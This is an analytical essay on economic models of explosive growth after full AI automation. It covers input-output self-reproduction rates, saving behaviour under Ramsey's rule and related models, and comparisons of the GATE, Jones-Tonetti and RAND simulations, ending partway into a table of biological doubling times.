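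Binder uses the old tables for a more concrete test, in which a computer program chooses the cheapest recipe for each product from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 sectors make products similar enough to compare across the years. Each recipe must also use inputs from its own period, so an aluminum smelter from 1972 must use the construction methods and even the law firms of 1972. The exceptions are robots and computing, which always come from 2017. The program picks the oldest methods for much of heavy industry and those of 1987 for most machinery.

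Comparisons in physical units, such as tons and kilowatt-hours, are more reliable than those in inflation-adjusted prices, which can't fully account for changes in quality. For example, a 1987 machine tool may look cheap partly because it did less than a modern one.

The old rates may also be too high because Binder applies the 2017 figures for spare capacity to every year. If American factories were running closer to capacity in 1947 than in 2017, after years of depression and war in which firms had built little for civilian use, they would have had less room to increase output. Some of the capital in a modern plant also controls pollution, and people living nearby would presumably still want that. These problems make the upper half of Binder's range doubtful, but they hardly affect the gain from eliminating offices.

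### Chips and other shortages that averages can hide

The tables list 398 industries, but the data on their capital use are grouped into only about 70 categories. A chip factory therefore appears to need as much capital per dollar of output as the average for its broader category. Advanced chip factories are exceptionally expensive, so the average probably understates how much capital they need. The averages would also hide a shortage of a specialized machine that only one or two companies can make.

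In reply to a similar concern, Binder argued that semiconductors are too small a part of the capital stock to hold back growth, even with pessimistic assumptions about cost. If chip production takes a long time to expand, the economy can make up for it by building a larger chip industry. He conceded that he might be missing a bottleneck because chips are "hidden within a larger sector".

The reply works for an input that is expensive but available. The test with robots and computing at ten times the cost also gives some protection against this kind of error. Neither helps if nobody can supply enough of a particular machine for several years at any price. The equations assume that each industry has already reached the right size, so they cannot show how long the chip industry would take to get there.

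### Using 2017 averages for a very different economy

Leontief's successful steel forecast covered five years of fairly ordinary growth. But in Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is today, and the share of metals such as steel and aluminum is 11 times today's. The tables record what the average plant needed in 2017, which may differ from what the next thousand plants would need. New plants could be better than average, as the productivity data suggest, but they could also need longer roads, deeper mines or sites that are harder to build on. The capital data cover only equipment and structures, not land.

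The model also treats the United States as a closed economy. US factories use many imported parts, and the model assumes that domestic plants could make these parts with as much capital as similar US industries use. This is a strong assumption for products such as advanced chips, in which other countries specialize, but other rich countries have similar rates, which makes a large error in the total less likely.

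Giving firms a choice of methods can never lower g*, because they could always keep the old one. The rate calculated from fixed recipes is therefore a safe minimum, unless a shortage makes one of those methods impossible. Oil is the clearest case where this could happen, so the all-electric rates are better guides beyond the first few doublings.

### What the maximum implies for actual growth

Binder distinguishes how fast the economy could grow with today's equipment from how fast it could grow with equipment chosen for growth, and his g* measures only the second. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine tools to grow that fast, and he estimates that moving to a faster-growing mix would take several years. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but thinks it gives very little evidence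 about how likely one is.

That criticism is fair, but the calculation rules out one common reason for expecting slow growth. Binder argues that no combination of construction delays and resource limits could hold the extra growth from full automation to the few percentage points that most economists predict from AI. He concludes that anyone who forecasts slow growth must assume that full automation won't happen.

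His own figures allow a rough test. Suppose that robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects, the economy runs on solar power and batteries, construction takes about a year, people consume half of net output, and plants still run at emergency levels of use. Growth would then be about 12% to 15% a year, depending on how the slowdowns combine. The economy would double roughly every five years, which is too slow to count as explosive but four or five times as fast as the world economy grows today.

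## Saving behavior: how much output would be reinvested

The maximum self-reproduction rate assumes that owners reinvest everything left after depreciation, and no country comes close to that. Gross private investment in the United States is about 18% of GDP, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, the sequel to Binder's input-output study. About 13 of those 18 percentage points go to buildings, equipment and housing, and most of the rest goes to software and research. Fast-growing countries have invested much more. China's gross investment rate has been above 40% for most of the past two decades, and South Korea and Singapore reached about 40% or more during their periods of rapid growth.

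### Why most US investment replaces old capital

If capital grows at the same rate as output, the part of gross investment that only replaces worn-out capital is

replacement share = δ / (δ + g)

where δ is depreciation and g is growth. With 5% depreciation and 2% growth, replacement takes 71% of gross investment. At China's 9.5% growth it would take 34%, and at 50% growth only 9%. Most US investment is replacement because the capital stock grows more slowly than it wears out.

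At 2019's capital-output ratio of 3.5, 2% growth requires net investment of only 7% of output. Saving more would run into diminishing returns, so this low rate is weak evidence of how much Americans would save if new machines kept returning 50% a year no matter how many they built.

### Ramsey's rule

In 1928 Frank Ramsey asked how much of its output a nation should save. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) sets out his answer. In it, a planner tries to maximize total well-being over all future time. Saving a unit of output yields more than one unit later, but the people who receive them will be richer, so each unit adds less to their well-being.

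Economists usually assume that when people consume C, an extra unit is worth C^(−η) to them. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra unit. If η is 2, doubling consumption cuts it to a quarter. The planner may also discount later well-being at a yearly rate ρ, which economists often call impatience.

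Suppose the planner invests one more unit at a return of r. The amount available grows at rate r, but each unit loses value at rate ηg because consumption is growing at rate g, and at rate ρ because it arrives later. On the best path, the planner can't gain by saving slightly more or slightly less, so the two sides must balance:

r = ρ + ηg, which gives g = (r − ρ) / η

In a fully automated economy, a unit of capital yields g* a year after depreciation, so r equals g*. If owners reinvest a share s of net output, capital grows at s × g*. Setting this equal to the best growth rate gives

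s = (1 − ρ/g*) / η

When g* is much larger than ρ, the net reinvestment share is close to 1/η.

The same rule explains why people save little now. Technology and the workforce limit growth, so capital accumulates until its return falls to the level where saving more isn't worthwhile. With 2% growth, η at 1.35 and ρ at 1%, that return is 3.7%. If machines can replace workers, the return no longer has to fall. Steigum (2011), in *Robotics and Growth*, found that long-run growth in an economy with robot capital can then depend on people's preferences as well as technology, and that a subsidy for saving would permanently raise that growth.

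Philosophers and economists have argued over ρ since Ramsey called discounting future well-being "ethically indefensible". The value of ρ matters a great deal at ordinary returns, but proportionally much less at very high ones. With a 5% return and η at 1.35, raising ρ from zero to 3% cuts the best growth rate from 3.7% to 1.5%. With a 59% return, the same change cuts it only from 43.7% to 41.5%.

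If impatience is zero and η is 1, the formula implies that the planner should reinvest everything forever, so nobody ever consumes. Ramsey avoided this by assuming that well-being has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and having the planner minimize the total shortfall from it. In the formula above, well-being has such a limit only if η is greater than 1.

### Evidence on η

*The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the relevant estimates of η at about 1 to 2. If η were much above 2, extra money would lose its value so quickly that people would cut their working hours sharply when their wages rose. Raj Chetty argued in 2006 that they don't cut them nearly that much. In a 2018 survey of more than 200 economists by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, the most common answer for η was 1 and the mean was 1.35.

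At 1.35, owners would reinvest about 74% of net output if impatience were negligible. The table uses Binder's maximum rate of 0.59, which assumes emergency use of plants and allows for construction delays.

| η | Share reinvested and doubling time, ρ = 1% | Share reinvested and doubling time, ρ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% (1.2 years) | 83% (1.4 years) |
| 1.35 | 73% (1.6 years) | 62% (1.9 years) |
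| 2 | 49% (2.4 years) | 42% (2.8 years) |

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives adjusted growth rates of 0.32 a year at emergency use (doubling every 2.2 years) and 0.57 with every plant running every hour of the week (doubling every 1.2 years). These rates are for an η of 1.5 and a ρ (impatience) of 10%, so owners would reinvest 55% to 60% of net output. Impatience of 10% is far above the usual 1% or so and allows for the risk that war or another disaster destroys people's savings.

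In a later article, Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months if the economy reinvests half its output. Growth at half the maximum rate of 0.59 per year would give 28 months, so Binder must be assuming a higher maximum rate or smaller losses from construction delays.

Even within the usual range of η, consumption could keep growth below the explosive threshold of 0.26, as in the bottom right cell of the table, where growth is about 0.25. If the economy ran on solar power and batteries, the maximum rate would fall to roughly 0.40. With the η and ρ that match Binder's adjusted rates, growth would then be 0.20, and output would double every three and a half years.

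The range of 1 to 2 may not hold for changes this large. Chetty's evidence concerns modest pay rises, while growth of 43% a year would make people 74 times richer in a decade. Extra consumption might lose value much faster once people had all the homes and travel they wanted, or more slowly if new products gave them something else to buy. The surveyed economists were also choosing values for a planner, and households, firms and governments may not save as a planner would.

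The formula is least believable in the first few years. With η at 1 and ρ at 1%, people would consume 1% of the capital stock each year. For the $34 trillion of US capital in Binder's calculation, that is $340 billion, or about a sixtieth of what Americans consume now. Nobody would accept such a cut, however rich it would make them later. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* therefore assumes that consumption never falls below today's level, and argues that economists have no good reason to trust any particular model of saving during such rapid change.

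### Richer owners and competing states

People who live on wages spend most of what they earn, while wealthy owners save a much larger share of their income. Automation would therefore tend to raise saving by moving income from workers to owners, even if neither group changed its habits. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* gives an example in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. If labor's share of income fell from 60% to 5%, average saving from each extra dollar would rise from 38 cents to 76.

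Owners who reinvest more would also come to own most of the economy's capital. Suppose a tenth of owners reinvest all their net income, the rest reinvest half, and both groups earn a return of 59%. The high savers would own half of all capital after seven and a half years and 68% after ten. Over those ten years, the share of the economy's net income that is reinvested would rise from 55% to 84%.

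Countries might save more to avoid falling behind. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvested all its output and the other reinvested half, the first would produce twice as much as the second after two years. Binder adds that a ban in one country would do little to stop growth elsewhere, and that if a country refused the technology, its rivals would get much richer.

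Rivalry would raise reinvestment only while governments thought they had time to build. A government that expected war within a year might spend its output on weapons instead of factories, which would lower saving because weapons don't produce more goods.

### Reasons to reinvest less

A high return makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes owners richer, so they can afford to consume more now. With η at 2 and ρ at 1%, owners would consume 3% of their capital each year at a 5% return and 30% at a 59% return. Even at the higher return they would reinvest about half their net income, so expecting to be richer would slow growth but not stop it. People might also pay for more consumption by borrowing against future income or selling shares that had risen in price, which would move resources into consumer goods while the economy was short of machine tools.

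Fear of catastrophe discourages saving because savers may not live to enjoy the result. In the formula, a 10% yearly chance of losing everything has the same effect as 10% impatience. That chance would have to be much higher for reduced saving alone to prevent fast growth. Even at 30%, owners with η at 1.35 would reinvest 36% of net output, and the economy would double in a little over three years.

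Danger could slow growth more by changing what people want to build than by reducing how much they save. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2013) considers technologies that can save lives or end them. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable. A society might therefore prefer safety to further growth, and Jones finds that the best rate of consumption growth can be far below the feasible rate, sometimes zero. In the ordinary Ramsey model, owners can respond to the risk of losing their savings only by saving less. When the danger comes from technology, they could also pay for safer technology or refuse to build something dangerous.

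Redistribution would move income back to people who spend more of it. Suppose owners would otherwise reinvest 70% of net output, but a government takes 30% of net output and gives it to people without wages, who save a tenth of what they receive. The reinvestment share falls to 52%. If the maximum growth rate is 0.59, growth falls from 0.41 to 0.31, which is a large reduction but still explosive. Imas prefers a public fund that gives everyone a stake in capital, like Alaska's Permanent Fund, because it would support spending without discouraging investment, which a tax on AI companies might do. Such a fund could also reinvest any earnings it didn't pay out.

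Many people might choose an easier life. Working hours have fallen as countries have grown richer, and someone whose pay doubled every few years could retire young. As long as some essential tasks still require people, early retirement would reduce how much the economy could produce. Under full automation, output would not depend on the hours people worked, so a preference for an easier life would slow growth only if owners stopped adding to their wealth or voters refused to allow more mines and factories near them.

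### When displaced workers stop saving

Some models reach a much more pessimistic result, in which automation reduces the saving that funds it. Edhan and Hellman trace this idea to a 2012 paper by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff, in which machines displace workers, who then have less income to save, which reduces later investment. In *Robots Are Us* (2015), Seth Benzell and colleagues show that the capital stock can shrink even as technology improves. As Imas summarizes their result, people who already own capital when automation arrives gain from it, but later generations lose.

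These models divide life into working years and retirement. Suppose output is 100 and workers earn 60. They save half, and those 30 units become the next generation's capital. Retired owners receive the other 40 and spend it all. Now suppose automation raises output to 110 but cuts wages to 20. If workers still save half, the next generation inherits 10 units of capital instead of 30, even though output has risen.

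With full automation, the young would earn no wages, so they could not buy the capital that retired owners wanted to sell. The owners would instead gradually consume their wealth. This would happen only if they left nothing to their children and no public fund, foundation or long-lived company kept reinvesting. It would also take a generation. An economy that doubled every two years would grow more than 30,000-fold in 30 years, so the shortage of savings would come too late to prevent an industrial explosion.

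Imas examines a different danger, in which owners save plenty but nobody invests the money. If owners already have all they want and displaced workers have nothing to spend, firms may see no reason to build. In one example, output is 100 and investment is 15 before automation. Keeping output at 100 afterwards would take investment of more than 50. Firms can't find enough profitable projects, interest rates can't fall far enough to help, and output drops to 37.

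In an economy of self-reproducing machines, investing more than half of output could be profitable, and is often optimal under Ramsey's rule. The collapse therefore requires firms to have few uses for new machines even though machines can do everything. That could happen if nobody would ever want the extra output, but people keep finding new things to buy, and states would have their own uses for it. Imas himself thinks the conditions for shrinking output are too extreme to be likely, although weak demand could still slow growth.

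### When machine income is enough

In Edhan and Hellman's model, workers and owners each save a fixed share of their income, and automation breakaway comes once the owners' savings alone can pay for upkeep and further automation. Suppose these cost 20 when output is 100, and that owners save 40% of their income and workers save 10%. If owners receive 40 in machine income, they save 16, and workers have to supply at least 4 of the 6 units they save. If automation then raises machine income to 51 while lowering output to 98, owners save 20.4, which is enough without the workers' savings if the cost is still 20.

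Investors might stop depending on those savings even sooner. In Edhan and Hellman's model, an investor's best plan can be to start using less of the workers' money while it is still useful, because wages may fall later and changing the source of finance quickly is expensive. The condition can also fail again after the economy has met it if each new stage of automation adds more to costs than to the owners' savings.

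### How a boom could outlast high share prices

In Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, workers save nothing, and owners save more as they grow richer because they value wealth for its own sake. The long-run interest rate at which they are willing to hold wealth W is

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where θ measures how much they value wealth itself. With ρ at 4%, they require a return of 4% if θW is zero but only 2% if it is 1. A richer group of owners will therefore keep a larger stock of capital even though it earns less.

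Once there is enough ordinary capital, firms add AI labor alongside it, and for a while the return on capital stops falling as more is built. As owners get richer, they require a lower return to keep saving. The economy can therefore settle in either of two states, one with little AI capital and one with a great deal. In the state with more AI capital, labor's share of income is lower, but wages are higher because workers have more ordinary capital to work with.

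The economy moves from the low-capital state to the high-capital state only if investors overestimate the return on capital for a time. High share prices then make it worthwhile to build data centers and other capital, and owners cut their own consumption to pay for it. If they have built enough by the time prices fall, the economy keeps growing toward the high-capital state. Otherwise, it returns to the low-capital state, and the owners bear the losses.

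In Caballero's model, the economy becomes permanently larger but doesn't keep growing faster. The model limits how much AI capital firms can use, because data, electricity and firms' own capacity to reorganize are scarce. Once firms reach that limit, the return on capital starts to fall again. If they could keep relaxing the limit by building more power plants and computers, the middle stage, where the return is constant, would last longer and look more like AK growth.

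The main disagreement among these models is over who saves:

| Model | Who saves | Effect of moving income from workers to owners |
|---|---|---|
| Benzell and colleagues | Workers, for retirement | Saving falls |
| Edhan and Hellman | Workers and owners, at fixed rates | Saving from machine income rises |
| Caballero | Owners, more as they get richer | Saving rises |

Caballero's assumption fits evidence that richer households save more of their income. It is the better guide to a fully automated economy, where workers' savings would hardly matter. The work of Benzell and colleagues is more relevant to the transition, when wages still pay for part of the investment and could fall before income from machines has grown enough to replace them.

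### AI investment in 2026

Companies have already increased AI investment quickly without any large rise in national saving. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) tracks capital spending at five firms, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026, or almost 50% a year. The 2026 figure equals about 2.4% of US GDP and about an eighth of US gross private investment, although some of the spending is abroad and not all of it is for AI.

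Five firms can expand this fast by drawing money, electrical equipment and construction workers away from other uses. If their spending kept growing at the same pace, it would equal all of today's US private investment in about five years. It could sustain that pace afterward only if Americans consumed a smaller share of output, foreigners lent more, or AI had already made the economy much larger.

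Some of the money invested in these firms comes from pension funds, and so from workers' wages. In Edhan and Hellman's terms, AI investment probably still depends on income from outside the machine economy. A fall in share prices or a rise in borrowing costs could therefore interrupt that investment, as in Caballero's failed transition. How much of the capital would survive depends partly on what the firms have bought. If chips wear out at 17% a year, about half would be gone after a four-year slump, but later investors could still use most of the data center buildings and power lines.

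## Simulations of the path from today's economy

Even if machines could do every job tomorrow, the economy would not immediately start doubling every year. As Binder notes, it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Restaurant meals cannot be turned into machine tools, so the industries that make capital goods would have to expand first.

### A small automated sector

Binder's simplest model of the transition keeps the existing economy at its present size and adds a fully automated sector beside it. Investors send a share i of existing output, Y, to the new sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. Its capital, K, therefore grows at the maximum self-reproduction rate, g*, plus whatever arrives from outside:

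change in K = g*K + iY

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (iY / g*) × (e^(g*t) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. Binder takes this to happen when K reaches κY, where κ is today's capital-output ratio, so the first doubling takes

t = (1/g*) × ln(1 + g*κ/i)

With κ at 3, the formula gives these times:

| Share of existing output invested | g* = 0.3 | g* = 0.6 | g* = 1.0 |
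|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 15 years | 8.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 12.5 years | 8.0 years |

Binder treats 13%, the current US rate of investment in physical capital, as a rough upper limit. Cutting the rate to 0.1% delays the doubling by only eight years when g* is 0.6, because the sector can grow 130-fold in that time. A few rich investors could therefore start the process without any rise in national saving.

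Two of the simplifications bias the estimate in opposite directions. Most of the 13% now replaces worn-out capital, so diverting all of it would shrink the old economy. If only about 4% of output were free to divert, the first doubling would take 6.4 years instead of 4.5. But a sector that grows at a rate of 0.6 must produce at least 60 cents of net output per dollar of capital, so it would match the old economy's output well before its capital reached three times Y. Correcting for both gives about 5.4 years.

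### Seventy-one industries

Binder's fuller simulation covers 71 US industries, because computing the best path for the 398 in his earlier tables would take too long. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows, and expansion can use only the output left after consumption, replacing worn-out capital and meeting other industries' needs.

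The planner tries to make the economy as large as possible by the end of the period, in the mix of industries that grows fastest. The turnpike theorem implies that the exact goal hardly matters over a long enough period. The amount and mix of goods consumed stay as they are today. Net exports and production methods also stay the same, except that robots and AI systems replace all workers.

Machinery and metal production double within months, because the economy makes so little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important industries, because they are already large and need a lot of capital per unit of output. Binder uses them as the best single measure of the economy's size because every industry needs energy.

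| Growth in utilities' output | Free labor | With robot and computing costs | With those costs and emergency use of plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Fourfold | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eightfold | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

In the last column, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the mix of industries is close to the fastest-growing mix, in which output would double about once a year.

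Tearing down existing capital for its parts would save a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most of them are being used to make things people need, and assets such as houses would be of little use in building a steel mill.

Construction delays matter much more. The next table shows how long utilities take to double when plants run at emergency levels and new capital takes time to become productive. The saving limit is the largest share of output the planner may invest, before depreciation. Consumption can't fall below today's level in any case.

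| Saving limit | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range. With a half-year delay and a 50% limit, the second doubling takes 2.3 years, a little over half as long as the first.

Raising the limit on the saving rate above about 70% makes almost no difference. The extra saving would have to be spent on machines, power plants and buildings, and the industries that make these are already expanding as fast as their own capacity allows. The planner also couldn't save that much at the start without cutting consumption. With consumption fixed at today's level and no delays, the saving rate passes 60% only in the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth.

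At emergency use, the simulated economy has more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Binder compares this with a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that factories could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. The estimate makes the early numbers believable, but it is a weak check because manufacturers shipped only tens of thousands of humanoids in the first half of 2026.

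The simulation probably makes the start too smooth. It has mature robots from the first day, and a planner who knows exactly what every industry will need, whereas real investors would have to find out. Like the more detailed tables, it could also miss a shortage of a specialized machine. Binder points out that the economy would probably have begun to shift toward capital goods before full automation, which would shorten the transition. The simulation begins with full automation, so it can't show when that will arrive.

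### GATE: automation from computing power

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the years before full automation. A planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, computer hardware, and research on chips and software. Some of the computing power trains more capable AI systems, and the rest runs them as "digital workers". These workers raise output, which gives the planner more to spend on each of these uses.

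In *GATE*, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the logarithm of the computing power used for training. For example, if full automation takes 100,000 times as much computing power as automating the first new task, each tenfold increase automates a fifth of the tasks that people did at the start. People and AI systems are interchangeable in automated tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so every task is essential. Building capital quickly costs extra. If the model's adjustment parameter is one year, adding 10% to the capital stock within a year costs 5% more than normal, and doubling it costs 50% more.

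In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in their model can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated 50% to 70%. They then made the model less favorable to growth by assuming that companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, that investors doubt full automation is possible, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

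Even a one-time gain could produce growth this fast for a while. At GATE's elasticity, automating 30% of tasks could raise the combined labor of people and machines at most 2.5-fold, even if machines did unlimited amounts of those tasks. Growth of 20% a year would use up that gain within about five years, and could last longer only if automation kept spreading.

GATE's decisive assumption is that any task becomes automatable with enough computing power and innovation, so automation never stops partway. This holds even in the version where investors see a 50% chance that it will stop at 30% of tasks. The model also leaves out robots, so AI software can do physical work without a body. It leaves out technological progress outside AI as well, and including that would make growth faster.

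GATE's investment figures far exceed actual spending. In the default run, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Adjusting for investors' doubts and the benefits that companies can't capture lowered the figure to about 15% of world output. The five large firms that Wachter and Wachter track were on course to spend about $0.76 trillion in 2026. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they can't fully explain the gap. A simpler explanation is that investors know about obstacles that the model omits, such as the need for robots.

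In the default run, the world economy also grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Epoch AI presents the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general pattern. The pattern still shows that essential tasks alone don't guarantee slow growth.

### Jones and Tonetti: automation at its historical pace

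Jones and Tonetti start from US history instead of computing power. In their model, research produces ideas, which make machines better at each task. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Automation also makes research more productive, which leads to more ideas and further automation.

To measure past automation, the researchers had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in the economy and in several industries, and estimate when firms automated each one. By this count, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The model combines these shares with data on output and incomes, and estimates that machines' productivity at automated tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at the remaining tasks. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points.

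Most of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 came from giving machines new tasks. If automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of that growth would not have happened. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, the tasks that people do soon limit output.

Jones and Tonetti illustrate this with an extreme case in which AI does unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. Output rises by only 18%. In Jones's example, a computer can invert a matrix quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. But 18% is the gain if the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were equally useful in all of them, the gain would be about 78%, or 6% a year if spread over a decade.

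The full simulation has two main versions. If automation continues as it has in private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy changes as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only after machines take over the last tasks. The calculations have changed as the paper has developed. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), by July 2026 the fastest scenario had growth rising to 13% by 2040.

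A January 2026 version explains why the acceleration is so slow. There, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of one-half and found output just 4% above its earlier trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The growth rate in a simplified form of the model is proportional to output raised to the power Φ − 1, where Φ measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. The time until the equations reach infinity is

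t = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

Their data imply that Φ is 1.4, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about a third. But at the initial growth rate of 1.4% a year, the first doubling would take 50 years, and output in the equations becomes infinite only after 178 years. Much of that wait is due to the low initial growth rate, since the same formula gives 25 years if growth starts at 10%.

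The results also depend heavily on uncertain figures. In the January version, a single 25% improvement in research productivity raised the gain by 2040 from 4% to 22%. In the March version, if tasks were automated only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI systems.

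The results depend mainly on the assumption that the pace of past automation, either across business or in the computer industry, can predict how soon machines will do the remaining tasks. This is a reasonable starting point if AI resembles earlier machines, but a poor one if a single system could learn most of those tasks at about the same time.

### RAND's tools and agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, compares two extreme futures. In "Tool World", AI makes human researchers more productive but never works alone. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace people in both production and research, and buying more computing power can increase the number of agents.

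Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges. Across the runs, one agent does the work of 1 to 10 people in production, and the number of agents that a unit of computing power can run varies by a factor of 1,000. Between 0.3% and 10% of output is spent on computing hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level.

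| Scenario | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's output in 2045 is 3.55 times Tool World's on average, but a few runs with very fast growth account for much of the difference. At the median growth rates, it would be only about 1.7 times as large. In 2% of runs, Agent World grows slightly more slowly than Tool World.

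Growth of 4.6% is modest for an economy with no essential human tasks. Sytsma finds that the number of agents per unit of computing power matters most, followed by the rate of investment in computing. In some runs, there is fewer than one agent for every ten people, so agents can replace workers but are too scarce to change the economy much. This fits the earlier finding that full automation brings fast growth only if artificial workers are cheap enough.

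Growth speeds up most in economies where agents make up at least 90% of researchers. These economies clearly grow faster than Tool World by 2045, but the size of the gap is uncertain because different parts of the study report it as 15, 25 or more than 30 percentage points a year.

The choice between the two worlds is an input to the model, so the study can't show which is more likely. It also leaves out energy shortages and the disruption of replacing workers, and assumes that developers already know how to keep autonomous AI safe.

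### Why the simulations disagree

| | GATE | Jones and Tonetti | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main input | Computing power | US automation since 1950 | Random draws for the cost and ability of agents |
| Last essential tasks | AI always automates them eventually | About 2060 if all industries follow computers, otherwise much later or never | None in Agent World; people keep working in Tool World |
| Reinvestment | The planner chooses, with about a quarter of output going to AI in the default run | 20% of output | 20% to 30% of output, and 0.3% to 10% for computing |
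| Growth | Over 20% with 30% of tasks automated | 2.5% by 2075, or infinite income around 2060 | 2.0% or 5.8% on average to 2045 |

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to the two groups' views on production bottlenecks. The simulations support this. In Jones and Tonetti's January version, growth eventually explodes if machines take over every task, but falls to 0.5% a year if people keep 3% of tasks forever. Replacing Tool World with Agent World nearly triples average growth in the RAND model. GATE has no setting in which automation stays incomplete, and it gives the fastest growth of the three.

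For anyone interested in this century, the date matters more than the final outcome. Jones and Tonetti's January version gives almost the same path for the first 75 years whether or not machines ever do the last 3% of tasks. Growth stays slow during those years because people still do much more than 3% of tasks.

Until the last tasks are automated, the elasticity of substitution between tasks also makes a large difference. If people still do a tenth of tasks, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a one-time gain of about 345-fold at GATE's elasticity of 0.6, but only 27-fold at Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. Once machines do everything, the elasticity no longer limits growth, so Bayesian Investor concentrates on when that will happen.

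The reinvestment rate also explains some of the gap. At Jones and Tonetti's starting capital-output ratio of 2.5, with 20% of output reinvested and 5% depreciation, capital would initially grow by only 3% a year even if full automation came tomorrow. Its growth would then speed up as machines improved. Owners who could earn very high returns would probably reinvest more than 20%, so a fixed rate makes the model understate growth after full automation. The fixed rate matters less while people still do essential tasks.

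### Can industry grow without automated services?

Jones and Tonetti name jobs that people might keep for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. Bayesian Investor replies that industry can expand without automating jobs like nursing and sport. Binder made a similar argument about doctors and babysitters.

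In Binder's small model, the automated sector needs a little of the old economy's output at the start and can then supply itself. Suppose it makes up 10% of output and grows by 50% a year while everything else grows by 2%. After ten years it would be 58 times as large, and total output at today's prices would be almost seven times as high, even though services had grown by only 22%. Industrial goods would become much cheaper relative to services, so living standards would rise by less than total output.

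The best reply is that industry has essential human tasks too. Jones and Tonetti apply their model to individual industries as well as the whole economy, and people still earn about half of the income from making computers and motor vehicles. Even an automated factory needs someone to repair its wiring and negotiate for its site, two of the jobs on their list. If robots couldn't do these jobs, a small industrial sector could hire people away from services for a while, but it would eventually run short of workers.

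The argument therefore narrows the list of tasks that matter but doesn't show when machines will do them. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. He argues that AI software is already general enough and that the remaining problems are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. Part of his evidence is that the length of computer tasks AI can complete has risen rapidly, and he extends this trend to physical work. That extension is the weakest step, because progress on longer software tasks is little evidence of how soon a robot's hands will last through years of factory use.

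Owners would also need a reason to keep expanding industry. If they mainly wanted more human care and attention, extra factories would be worth less to them, and they might stop reinvesting long before industry reached any physical limit.

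## Biology and engineering: how fast self-replicating systems double

The growth rates so far come from machines and methods that people have already used. Binder estimates that the best of these would let an automated economy double in four to eight months. Living things copy themselves far faster, and engineers have designed machines that might copy themselves in weeks. Both give some idea of how fast an economy could double once engineers had redesigned its machines for faster growth.

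### Doubling times in living things

| Organism | Doubling time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a marine bacterium | 9.8 minutes | Rich broth with sea salt, 37°C |
| *E. coli*, a gut bacterium | About 20 minutes | Standard laboratory conditions |
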